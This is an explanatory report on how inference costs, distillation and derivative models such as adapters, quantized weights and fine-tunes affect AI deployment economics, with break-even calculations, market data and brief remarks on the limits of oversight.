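# Will inference costs shift AI deployment to specialized distilled models, and can oversight keep up?

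## Background: inference costs, distillation and the kinds of derivative model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies rent these models by the request or run them on their own machines, and every answer uses chip time and electricity. That expense is the inference cost, which is separate from the cost of training the model. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, tend to cost the most to run. A business that sends the same kind of request a million times a month therefore has a reason to look for something cheaper. One candidate is a model trained for that single job, often on a frontier model's answers. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation.

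### What a token costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To produce a token, a model uses its parameters (or weights), the values set by training, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token based on these scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model needs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a rule of thumb that *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) builds on. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, and one with 8 billion needs about 16 billion.

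Many of the largest models run only part of their network for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, the layers contain many parallel blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Only the parameters used for that token, called active parameters, count towards the arithmetic. *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, and says the router chooses 16 of 896 experts. By Erdil's rule, that makes about 208 billion operations per token, instead of the 5.6 trillion needed to run every parameter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* model card describes the same design as a way to "decouple" total capacity from serving cost.

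Decouple is a little strong, because arithmetic is only half of the bill. A chip must fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply anything. In Erdil's simplest case, a single chip and short texts, the time for one step is whichever of two terms is larger:

time per step = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, C the operations the chip can do per second, and b the number of requests it handles together. With one request, the chip reads the entire model to produce each token, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Requests in a large batch share one read, so a vendor with heavy traffic gets a low cost per token. A company running a private model with few requests may not, which is one reason why switching to a private model saves money only above some volume.

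Large batches also undo part of the apparent memory saving from experts, because different requests use different experts. One token uses under 2% of Kimi K3's experts in a layer, but 256 requests together use about 99% of them if the router spreads its choices evenly. The model does as much arithmetic per token as a 104-billion-parameter network but needs the memory of a 2.8-trillion-parameter one.

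The rule is even less accurate for long inputs, because attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to the earlier ones, takes more computation as the text grows. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that at a length of one million tokens, its V4-Pro model needs only 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. DeepSeek achieved this reduction by redesigning attention.

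### Three forms of distillation

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form. The paper cites earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had compressed groups of models into one. The motive was already the cost of deployment. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives better answers, but few companies can afford to run many networks for every user.

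Their central observation concerns wrong answers. An image classifier that sees a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot". The ratio between those two carries information about how the classifier generalizes, and a plain label ("BMW") throws it away. At ordinary settings such probabilities are too close to zero to influence training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. A network turns its raw scores z into probabilities q by the softmax formula, with a temperature T that is normally 1:

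qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a teacher has to continue "take the tablet with" and the vocabulary holds three words: water, milk and sand. Its scores are 6, 3 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities come out at 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At T = 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can now learn from the difference between milk and sand. The developer runs both networks on the same prompt at the same raised temperature and measures the gap with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's:

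KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A student at 60%, 20% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.046, where a perfect match would give zero. The paper minimizes cross-entropy, which differs from this divergence only by a quantity that does not depend on the student. Training then changes each of the student's scores in proportion to (q − p)/T, so water and milk go up and sand goes down. If the developer also trains on the correct answers, the softened part of the loss needs to be multiplied by T², because its gradients shrink roughly as 1/T². Once trained, the student runs at T = 1.

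On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network, the student, was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one bias value, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. This suggests that developers may not be able to fully control what a student learns by choosing its training examples.

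The second form doesn't require the teacher's probabilities. The teacher writes answers, and the student trains on them like any other text. With enough samples, this approaches the same target, because at T = 1 the teacher in the example writes "water" 95 times in a hundred and "milk" about five times. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, formally treats training on teacher-written sequences as minimizing the "forward" divergence described above, which is weighted by the teacher's probabilities. This form is attractive in practice because anyone who can buy the teacher's answers can use it.

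The weakness of this method is that the student learns to continue the teacher's sentences but in use has to continue its own. An early mistake that the teacher would never make leaves the student continuing text unlike any of its training examples, and errors compound. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, likens this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. The guide also cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not its factual accuracy.

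On-policy distillation, the third form, has the student write and the teacher grade. For each token that the student produces, the teacher supplies the probability it would have given that token, and the penalty is

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

At T = 1, a student that again splits 60/20/20 between water, milk and sand receives a penalty of about 4.4 when it writes "sand" and −0.5, a small reward, when it writes "water". The average penalty over the student's own output is the "reverse" divergence, KL(q‖p). Minimising it pushes the student to settle on something the teacher finds likely and drop the rest. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, also trains the model on its own attempts but gives only one grade for a whole answer. Thinking Machines quote figures from the developers of Qwen3, an Alibaba model family, for a student that initially scored 55.0%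 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. A capable narrow model has become much cheaper to make, at least for a developer who can query the teacher's probabilities as well as its text.

Developers now use all three forms, and for more than compression. Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models, published a survey of technical reports, *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), which finds the classic large-to-small use "still everywhere" alongside a newer one. In the newer use, several laboratories train separate experts for mathematics, code and other areas, all usually the same size, and distil them into a single general model. They do this because skills from one round of reinforcement learning tend to decay in the next. Some developers drop the separate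 teacher. The makers of the coding model Composer 2.5 add a hint to the prompt, then train the model to match its hinted behaviour without the hint. Google appears to have changed the 2015 recipe little, based on The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a transcript of a company podcast from May 2026. It now uses one very good teacher instead of an ensemble of fifty, with some modest tweaks.

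### Cheap, small, specialized, distilled

These four words describe separate properties, though public debate often treats them as one description. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is distilled, since DeepSeek trained it on-policy against more than ten specialist teachers. But it has 1.6 trillion parameters and does general work, so it is neither small nor specialized. Its teachers were specialized but not small.

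The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its active parameters or its total parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a modest 13 billion active parameters but 284 billion in total, more than most offices could host. Open-weight models are also not necessarily cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses that the company did not price it "as a discount substitute".

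A model that costs less per token may not cost less per task. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning problems when it is allowed to use more tokens for thinking, which raises its cost. Using the large model can sometimes cost less than adding a small one. Chat services commonly use a separate small model for tasks such as deciding whether a question needs a web search, but that model has to process the whole conversation again. DeepSeek removed the extra model by having V4, which has already processed the conversation, do several of these tasks.

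A model can have most or all of these four properties. According to 9to5Google, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July 2026, a version of its light Flash model for finding and repairing security flaws, at a lower price per token than larger models. It is specialized and comparatively cheap, and its parent belongs to a distilled family, though Google does not publish its size. The distinctions matter for oversight because the properties raise different concerns. Distillation affects what behaviour a model inherits, size affects who can run it unobserved, and specialization increases the number of models that someone would have to test.

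### The kinds of derivative

A derivative is any model made from another, its parent. The most straightforward kind is a smaller model that a developer makes from its own larger one. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives Google's Gemini Flash, distilled from larger Gemini models, as the standard example. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist and one of the three inventors of distillation, says in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that a company needs a frontier model before it can distil one, and that for several generations the new Flash has matched or beaten the previous, larger Pro. If he is right, cheaper models can take over much of the use of frontier models, but developers will still have a reason to train frontier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) is less specific about the model's origin, describing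 it only as built off the "Gemini 3 Pro reasoning foundation".

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a firm's support tickets, and adjusts its weights to fit that material. It can also weaken abilities the model already had. When Thinking Machines trained a small Qwen model on internal company documents, the model became worse at following instructions, so the company used an earlier version of it as a teacher to restore that ability. Some models are both fine-tuned and distilled. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, for example, are open-weight Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on text generated by the larger R1.

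An adapter achieves much of this without changing the original weights. In the common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix (16.8 million values), a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 values, or 1.6% as many. One copy of the parent can serve many customers, each with a different adapter. Adapters lose some quality compared with full fine-tuning. In Thinking Machines' mathematics trial, a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after training on teacher-written text and by 6% after on-policy distillation.

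Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits and isn't intended to change the model's skills. Kimi K3's parameters take roughly 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, compared with 5.6 at 16. Using fewer bits lowers p in Erdil's formula, which reduces the time spent reading memory. The arithmetic doesn't necessarily get faster, and DeepSeek notes that on existing hardware its 4-bit format has no higher peak speed than 8-bit. Rounding introduces errors, so Moonshot and DeepSeek both simulate it during training to help the model adapt. But if someone else quantizes a downloaded model after training, its developer may never have tested the resulting weights.

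The last kind is a student trained on a rival's outputs. Its maker needs only an account with the rival, though Anthropic has reported campaigns by Chinese firms that used a great many. Toner points out that this method cannot steal an entire model. The student has its own weights and training history, and the teacher's answers are only part of what it was trained on, so the model file may not show that the teacher was used.

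### Oversight

In this report, oversight covers four activities. Developers run safety evaluations before release to find out what harm a model could do and how reliably it stays within its limits. They also give it alignment training, which is meant to make it follow intended values and refuse harmful requests. Whoever operates the model can monitor its use. Toner says the leading US companies do this in several layers, "with mixed success", and warns that stricter filters would also flag legitimate customers. Finally, the law places duties on providers, who are responsible for a model or system, and on deployers, who use it. Most of these practices developed around a few large models running on their developers' own servers. An evaluation result applies only to the weights that the evaluator tested, and a vendor can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. A derivative model may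 have new weights, run on hardware that the original developer doesn't control, and belong to a company that has never employed a safety researcher.

This raises two questions. The first is whether inference costs will move a large share of AI work from frontier models to specialized distilled ones. The Latent Space interviewer suggested to Dean that within two generations a Flash model would do basically everything most people want. Dean agreed that this would be true if people kept asking for the same things, but he doubted they would, saying that users give models harder tasks as the models improve. The second question is whether testing, alignment training, monitoring and law can cover the work wherever it is done.

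## Cost models: when a specialized model pays for itself

A company that builds its own model pays a large sum at the start and a hosting bill every month. In return, it stops paying a vendor by the token. Whether this saves money depends mostly on how many tokens the company uses.

### The break-even volume

Let B be the cost of building the model, T its useful life in months and G the monthly cost of hosting it. The rented alternative costs p per token, and c is what one more token costs on the company's own model. In a month with V tokens, renting costs pV and owning costs B/T + G + cV. These are equal when

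V = (B/T + G) / (p − c)

Below this break-even volume, renting is cheaper. If c is as high as p, owning never pays.

Suppose a firm spends $60,000 to build a model that sorts support tickets and expects to use it for 12 months. It rents one GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, for $5 an hour, or $3,650 in an average month of 730 hours. The model it would otherwise rent costs $5 per million tokens. The firm pays for its GPU whether or not the chip is busy, so c is close to zero until the chip is full. Fixed costs are $5,000 + $3,650 = $8,650 a month, so the break-even volume is 1.73 billion tokens a month. At 2,000 tokens per ticket, that is 865,000 tickets a month.

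Few support desks are that busy, and the break-even volume can easily be higher. Suppose the vendor also sells a small model that sorts tickets well enough, at $0.50 per million tokens. Break-even then rises to 17.3 billion tokens a month. If something better makes the firm's model obsolete after six months, B/T doubles to $10,000. The firm then needs 2.73 billion tokens a month to break even against the large model, or 27.3 billion against the small one.

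Vendors actually charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. A ticket sorter mostly reads, so the assumed ratio is nine input tokens to one output token. The table applies that ratio to Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, using prices from its product pages *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The firm's own costs are the same as above.

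| Rented model | Input / output price per million tokens | Blended price | Break-even per month, 12-month life | Break-even per month, 6-month life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $11.20 | 0.8 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $5.60 | 1.5 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $2.80 | 3.1 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.14 | 62 billion | 98 billion |

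So $5 is a fair price for a strong general model, but $0.50 is too high for a small one, because Haiku charges that much for output alone. The firm would need 31 million tickets a month for a custom model to cost less than Haiku. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs exactly the same as Haiku, so the low price is not one vendor's promotion. Long documents improve the case for the custom model somewhat, because Haiku's price rises fivefold for prompts above 100,000 tokens, which lowers the threshold to 12 billion tokens. Luna, however, keeps its low price for prompts of up to 272,000 tokens.

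Discounts, however, raise the thresholds in the table. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for work that can wait, which doubles every threshold. It also lists much lower prices for input that the model has recently processed, such as long instructions repeated with each ticket.

The hosting figure is on the high side for an H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists one at $4.50 an hour, while an index of completed rentals was at $2.74 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower rate, G is about $2,000, and break-even against a $5 model falls from 1.73 to 1.4 billion tokens. The drop is modest because most of the fixed cost in this example comes from building the model.

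A second problem is that, at the volumes needed to beat Haiku, the firm's one GPU would have to process 23,500 tokens every second, day and night, and c would no longer be close to zero. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that sells GPU price data, puts the computing cost of a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100 at $0.68 per million output tokens under ordinary load. A model a tenth of that size might cost $0.07, half of Haiku's blended price. (This is rough, and reading input costs less than writing output.) If the firm rents GPUs only as it needs them, G becomes part of c, and break-even is $5,000 / ($0.14 − $0.07), or about 71 billion tokens a month, which would cost about $10,000 on Haiku.

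Published estimates are often much more favorable to owning hardware, in good part because they use old prices. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that running the open-weight model Magistral Small on a single $2,000 consumer GPU pays back the hardware in 0.4 to 3.0 months, depending on which commercial model it replaces. The study puts that GPU's capacity at 95 million tokens a month. Those tokens would cost $47.50 at Haiku's output price, so the hardware would take 42 months to pay back, before electricity. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates break-even for a workload of 30 million tokens a day, which it describes as typical of a small team or department. That workload would cost $126 a month at Haiku's blended price.

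### Idle chips and shared ones

A rented GPU costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so the cost per token is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it processes in that hour. At 10% of capacity, each token costs ten times as much as at full capacity. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Ornn gives $0.26 per million output tokens at full capacity, compared with $0.68 under ordinary load.

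*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) shows this effect for Mixtral, an open-weight model. In its estimates, self-hosting is cheaper at any level of traffic if idle time is ignored, but with idle time included, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are cheaper below about 1.5 to 2 requests per second. At five requests per second, Mixtral costs $3.16 per million tokens, which is lower than all the commercial prices in the comparison but six times the current price of Haiku 5.5 output.

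Low traffic also means small batches, so fewer requests share each reading of the model's weights. A firm can delay requests to form larger batches, but only for work that can wait, and vendors already process that kind of work at half price.

Hosting costs also rise in steps. In the cost model of *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a model's total parameters determine how many GPUs one copy needs, and its active parameters determine how many tokens that copy can produce. A firm that needs 1.1 copies has to rent GPUs for two, so a firm that has broken even can start losing money again after a small increase in usage.

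Adapters, the small add-on matrices that specialize a frozen parent model, offer a way around much of this, because many of them can share one copy of the parent. Requests for different adapters can even share a batch: the GPU reads the large weights once for all of them, then does the small extra multiplication for each adapter. If n specialists share one base, each carries only part of the hosting cost:

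V = (B/T + G/n) / (p − c)

With 20 adapters, hosting per adapter falls from $3,650 to $183, and break-even against a $5 model falls from 1.73 to 1.04 billion tokens. The gain is limited because each adapter still costs $60,000 to build. If an adapter cost $10,000, break-even would be about 200 million tokens a month, or 100,000 tickets, which many more companies could reach. Against Haiku, break-even would still be 7.3 billion tokens.

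A hosting company can also pool many customers' adapters and charge each customer by the token, which leaves customers with no fixed hosting cost. Their specialists then run on one operator's servers, where somebody could at least monitor them. But an adapter works only with the parent model it was trained on, so moving to a better parent means retraining and retesting all 20 adapters.

### Building, testing and replacing

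Training is a small part of the cost. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that 10,000 to 100,000 examples and a few GPU-hours are enough to fine-tune a small model. If Opus 5.5 writes 100,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, the data costs $1,120 at the blended price above. Ten GPU-hours at $4.50 each add $45. The total of $1,165 is about 2% of the $60,000.

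Most of the remaining cost is labor. *Knowledge Distillation for Production*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends checking 5 to 10% of the examples by hand. Checking 5% of 100,000 examples at two minutes each takes about 167 hours. The post also recommends a separate test on 200 to 500 of the hardest cases, then two weeks of running both the old and new models on all traffic while showing customers only the old model's answers. It warns that student models often match the teacher on typical inputs but fall 15 to 20 points behind on rare ones. It gives no source for those numbers, so they are better read as a general warning.

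Fine-tuning can also damage behavior that the firm isn't testing. Vercel, a hosting company that sells routing software, advises developers to run a fixed test of general abilities after every round of fine-tuning, because a model's score on the task it was tuned for can rise while its refusals or formatting get worse. A firm that builds a model to save money has an incentive to skip this test.

The model needs retraining as new products and complaints change the tickets. If retraining costs $15,000 a quarter, it adds $5,000 a month, the same as cutting the model's life from 12 months to six.

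The payback period depends heavily on the price of the tokens saved. *TRACER* (2026) describes a trained component that shortens what an AI agent keeps from its tools' output. The component cost $2,800 to train and saves about 39,000 input tokens per session. At 1,000 sessions a day, it pays for itself in 24 days if tokens cost $3 per million, and in 42 days if they cost about $1.70. At Haiku's price of $0.10, it takes almost two years. These figures exclude integration, maintenance, retries and the cost of running the component.

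Two years is longer than most cheap models stay competitive. Haiku 5.5 came out just under a year after Haiku 4.5, at a tenth of the price per token for shorter prompts. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reports company figures in which the newer model scored 72.4% on a computer-use test, up from 15.7%, and 39.2% on a set of command-line tasks, up from zero. Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, according to Willison's test, so the real price cut is nearer 87%. A firm that built its ticket sorter in late 2025 to undercut Haiku 4.5 needed to process about 6 billion tokens a month to break even, but a year later it needed 49 billion, counting tokens the same way.

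By contrast, GPU rents rose, with one-year H100 contracts going from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Vendors face the same market, but they can offset higher rents by using better models and keeping their chips busier, which a firm with one fixed model can't easily do.

The advantage of owning the weights is that a firm can keep a working system for as long as the job stays the same. A vendor can withdraw a model, and Anthropic guarantees Haiku 5.5 only until October 7, 2027.

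### Routing, and errors nobody notices

A firm doesn't have to choose one model for everything. It can send every request to a small model first and pass on the ones that the small model can't handle. If the small model costs s per request, the large one L, and the firm escalates a share e, the average cost is

cost per request = s + e·L

This average is less than L as long as e is below 1 − s/L. For a 2,000-token ticket at the blended prices, Haiku costs $0.00028 and Opus costs $0.0112. If the firm escalates 26% of tickets, the average is $0.00028 + 0.26 × $0.0112 = $0.0032, which is 71% less than sending everything to Opus. If it escalates 10%, the average is $0.0014 and the saving is 87.5%.

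The 26% comes from tests of RouteLLM, a research system that predicts which model a query needs and sends it directly to that model. Vercel reports that RouteLLM kept 95% of GPT-4's performance on a conversation benchmark while sending 26% of queries to GPT-4. On a different benchmark, the same routers performed close to chance until their developers added training data, so a firm has to measure e on its own traffic.

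In the 26% case, Haiku accounts for only 9% of the bill, so replacing it with a specialist would save at most 9%, even if the specialist cost nothing to run. But a specialist that handled enough extra tickets to cut escalation from 26% to 16% would save $0.00112 per ticket, four times the cost of the Haiku call. When small models are this cheap, the financial case for a specialist depends much more on its accuracy than on its cost per token.

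Accuracy matters even more when nobody catches the mistakes. Let d be the extra share of requests in which a wrong answer from the small model gets through and the large model would have been right, and let E be the cost of such an error:

cost per request = s + e·L + d·E

When 26% of tickets are escalated, routing saves $0.008 per ticket. If a misdirected ticket costs $5 in staff time, one extra undetected error per 625 tickets cancels the saving. The API bill won't include this cost, which falls on another department or the customer.

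Some errors make the system look cheaper. Many systems escalate when the small model's confidence score is low, and *Knowledge Distillation for Production* warns that students can have high confidence where their teachers had low confidence. Such a student escalates less, so e falls while d rises. Checking a random sample of the answers the small model kept would expose the problem, but would require some large-model calls or human time.

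### NVIDIA's argument for small models

Belcak and colleagues argue that small language models will take over most of the work in AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps and call tools. They define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. The paper comes from NVIDIA's research arm, though Belcak and colleagues state that the views are their own. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the subject because it offers models and software for building agents, which its developer blog presents alongside the paper.

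Belcak and colleagues argue that agents leave most of a general model's abilities unused, because long prompts and surrounding code confine it to a few repetitive jobs, such as extracting a date or choosing a tool. They also argue that small models are already good enough for these jobs, citing xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o at calling tools.

The paper discusses the objection that a larger model of the same generation understands language better. It argues that fine-tuning can close the gap on a narrow task, that a small model can afford to use more tokens for reasoning, and that agents break hard problems into simple parts anyway.

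Long tasks are harder because errors compound. If a task has 50 steps, each succeeds independently 99% of the time, and nothing corrects a failure, the whole task succeeds 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. A specialist that looks almost as good as a frontier model on single steps can therefore be much worse over the whole task. If checks catch and repair 90% of the errors made at 99% per step, overall success rises from 61% to 95%. Code can check a date's format, but it often can't tell whether the date is correct.

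An experiment that Vercel describes gives some support to the case for small models. Researchers paired a planning model with helper models of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks. When the planner reasoned before delegating, helper size made almost no difference, with scores of 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6. When it didn't, the scores were 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3. The experiment used only one model family, and the systems still failed most of the tasks even with good planning, so the results may not apply to agents that usually succeed.

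The paper estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. That is close to the ratio of the parameter counts, 10 to 25, as expected from the arithmetic rule. The estimate fits newer designs less well. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 7-billion-parameter model, though it needs far more memory.

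Economies of scale weaken the estimate further. A model that is 20 times cheaper at full load loses its whole cost advantage if its GPU is busy 5% of the time and the large model's is always busy. Belcak and colleagues accept this objection, as well as the one about the cost of hiring people to run the system, and write that the "jury is still out". They expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help. Shared adapters would also help, but a vendor can use all the same techniques.

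The paper's remaining premise is that small models are easier to manage. A developer can use the agent's logs to train one to produce exactly the format that the surrounding code expects, and can change its behaviour overnight. This partly addresses the problem of falling prices, since a firm that can move quickly to a better small base model doesn't have to stay with an outdated one. But the firm still has to repeat the testing, and retraining can't restore the margin when a vendor cuts its price tenfold.

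The labs' own cheap models are, I think, the most damaging objection, because they leave nearly every premise intact.

Even if agents spend most of their time on narrow jobs that small models can do cheaply, a company can rent Haiku or Luna instead of building its own model. Anthropic already sells models for both coordinating agents and doing the narrow jobs. It describes Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate hundreds of subagents, and lists subagent tasks among the uses of Haiku 5.5. NVIDIA's paper makes a much stronger case for small models than for specialized ones. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that agrees with NVIDIA on using small models by default, reserves large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgment.

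### Many specialists or a few cheap generalists

High volume favours specialized models, but only if the task stays the same long enough to recover the cost of building one. The cost of errors can matter more than volume or task stability. Suppose a specialized model makes one fewer $5 error per 1,000 tickets than Haiku. A million tokens cover 500 tickets, so the benefit is $2.50 per million tokens, far more than Haiku's price of $0.14. Break-even falls from 62 billion tokens to 3.3 billion. If the specialized model instead makes one more such error per 1,000 tickets than Haiku, it never recovers its building cost.

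Some organizations can't use a vendor. In a July 2025 letter about the paper, which NVIDIA published, Alexei Novikov pointed out that privacy and secrecy rules keep many financial firms from using outside AI services. Such a firm has to compare a specialized model with a larger open-weight model on its own hardware. If one GPU can replace four, the firm saves $10,950 a month, more than twice the $5,000 monthly cost of building the specialized model. Phones and machines without a reliable connection also need models that fit on the device, whatever a vendor charges.

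Irregular traffic, changing tasks and many small tasks favour cheap general-purpose models. Consider a company with ten tasks of 500 million tokens a month each. Ten specialized models that cost $60,000 each to build and share one GPU would cost $53,650 a month, nearly twice the $28,000 for Opus. If the company can build each one as an adapter for $10,000, the total drops to about $12,000 a month, which is less than Opus. Haiku would cost $700 a month for all ten tasks, if it does them well enough.

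## Market data: what buyers pay for and use

The calculations so far suggest that most companies should rent a cheap general model and only a few should build their own. Purchase records give some idea of what companies actually do. Most of the public records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models from different vendors through one account. OpenRouter publishes each model's price and the number of tokens it processes. Switching models there is easy, so a buyer who cares mainly about price has little reason to stay with an expensive one.

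However, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market or less. Its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, while large companies often buy directly from a vendor.

### Prices collapsed, but buyers kept paying the same

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's records with usage data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It groups models by their score on an index of eight benchmarks and tracks the lowest price in each group. The lowest price for models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell roughly a thousandfold in two years.

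That is about the most favorable way to measure the fall in price. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, puts the fall at 50-fold over three years, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens. A very cheap model may match GPT-4 on benchmarks without doing a particular customer's job as well. But even a 50-fold fall would overturn most of the break-even calculations above.

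Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models, after adjusting for benchmark score, model age, developer and a few technical features. Many companies can host the same open-weight model and undercut each other, whereas a closed model's developer controls its price.

Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly moved in 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. The quality of the models they used improved, with the median score, weighted by tokens, rising from 0.30 in January to 0.44 at the end of the year. A shorter version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, keeps this finding. It describes firms as "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall" (quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*). If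 companies had mainly been moving settled jobs to the cheapest adequate model, the average price should have fallen.

In December 2025, about 90% of tokens went to models scoring around 0.6 or lower, when the top model scored above 0.7. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32 and paid only $0.17 per million input tokens. Translation is narrow and repetitive, which makes it a good candidate for a specialized model, but there is very little left to save at that price.

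The market also changes quickly. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 existed in February of that year. A firm that fine-tunes a model commits to one base model, which most other buyers may stop using within a year.

### One firm, one model

Azure's data shows usage by individual firms, which OpenRouter's public data does not. The share of Azure's AI customers using a single model in a given month fell from more than 75% in mid-2023 to slightly above 50% by mid-2025. Most firms that used several models still put over 90% of their usage on one of them, and Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting.

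A company with a separate specialist model for each job would spread its usage over several models, and a company that routed requests by difficulty probably would too. A substantial minority of companies gave a second model at least 15% of their usage, so some of them may have been routing. But in mid-2025, most firms still rarely chose models task by task.

The Azure data may overstate how many firms use only one model. Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time and didn't yet offer Anthropic's, so a firm that bought GPT-4o on Azure and Claude elsewhere counts as a one-model firm. Firms may also have become less likely to rely on one model since then. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, SlashData's report on the survey, found that half of them used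 both open and closed models. The survey doesn't show how they divided the work between models, and by Azure's measure a developer who tries a second model once also counts as a multi-model user.

### Small open-weight models lost share

*State of AI* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on model size. In it, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analyzed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. They work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They divided open-weight models into small (under 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more). Over the year to November 2025, small models' share of open-weight usage fell, although developers kept releasing new ones. Medium and large models gained share. The medium group had barely existed before Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, a programming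 model, in November 2024.

The small models were little used despite their low prices. Qwen 2 7B cost about $0.05 per million tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly $2, yet Sonnet processed about 9,000 times as many tokens. The comparison is a little unfair because Qwen 2 7B was an old model by then, but IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, which was newer and even cheaper, was used about as little.

These size classes are based on total parameters, not active ones. A buyer who switched from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would move from the small class to the large one, even though the new model does less arithmetic per token. So the figures are good evidence that buyers aren't moving to models that fit on a laptop, but weaker evidence that they aren't moving to models that are cheap to run.

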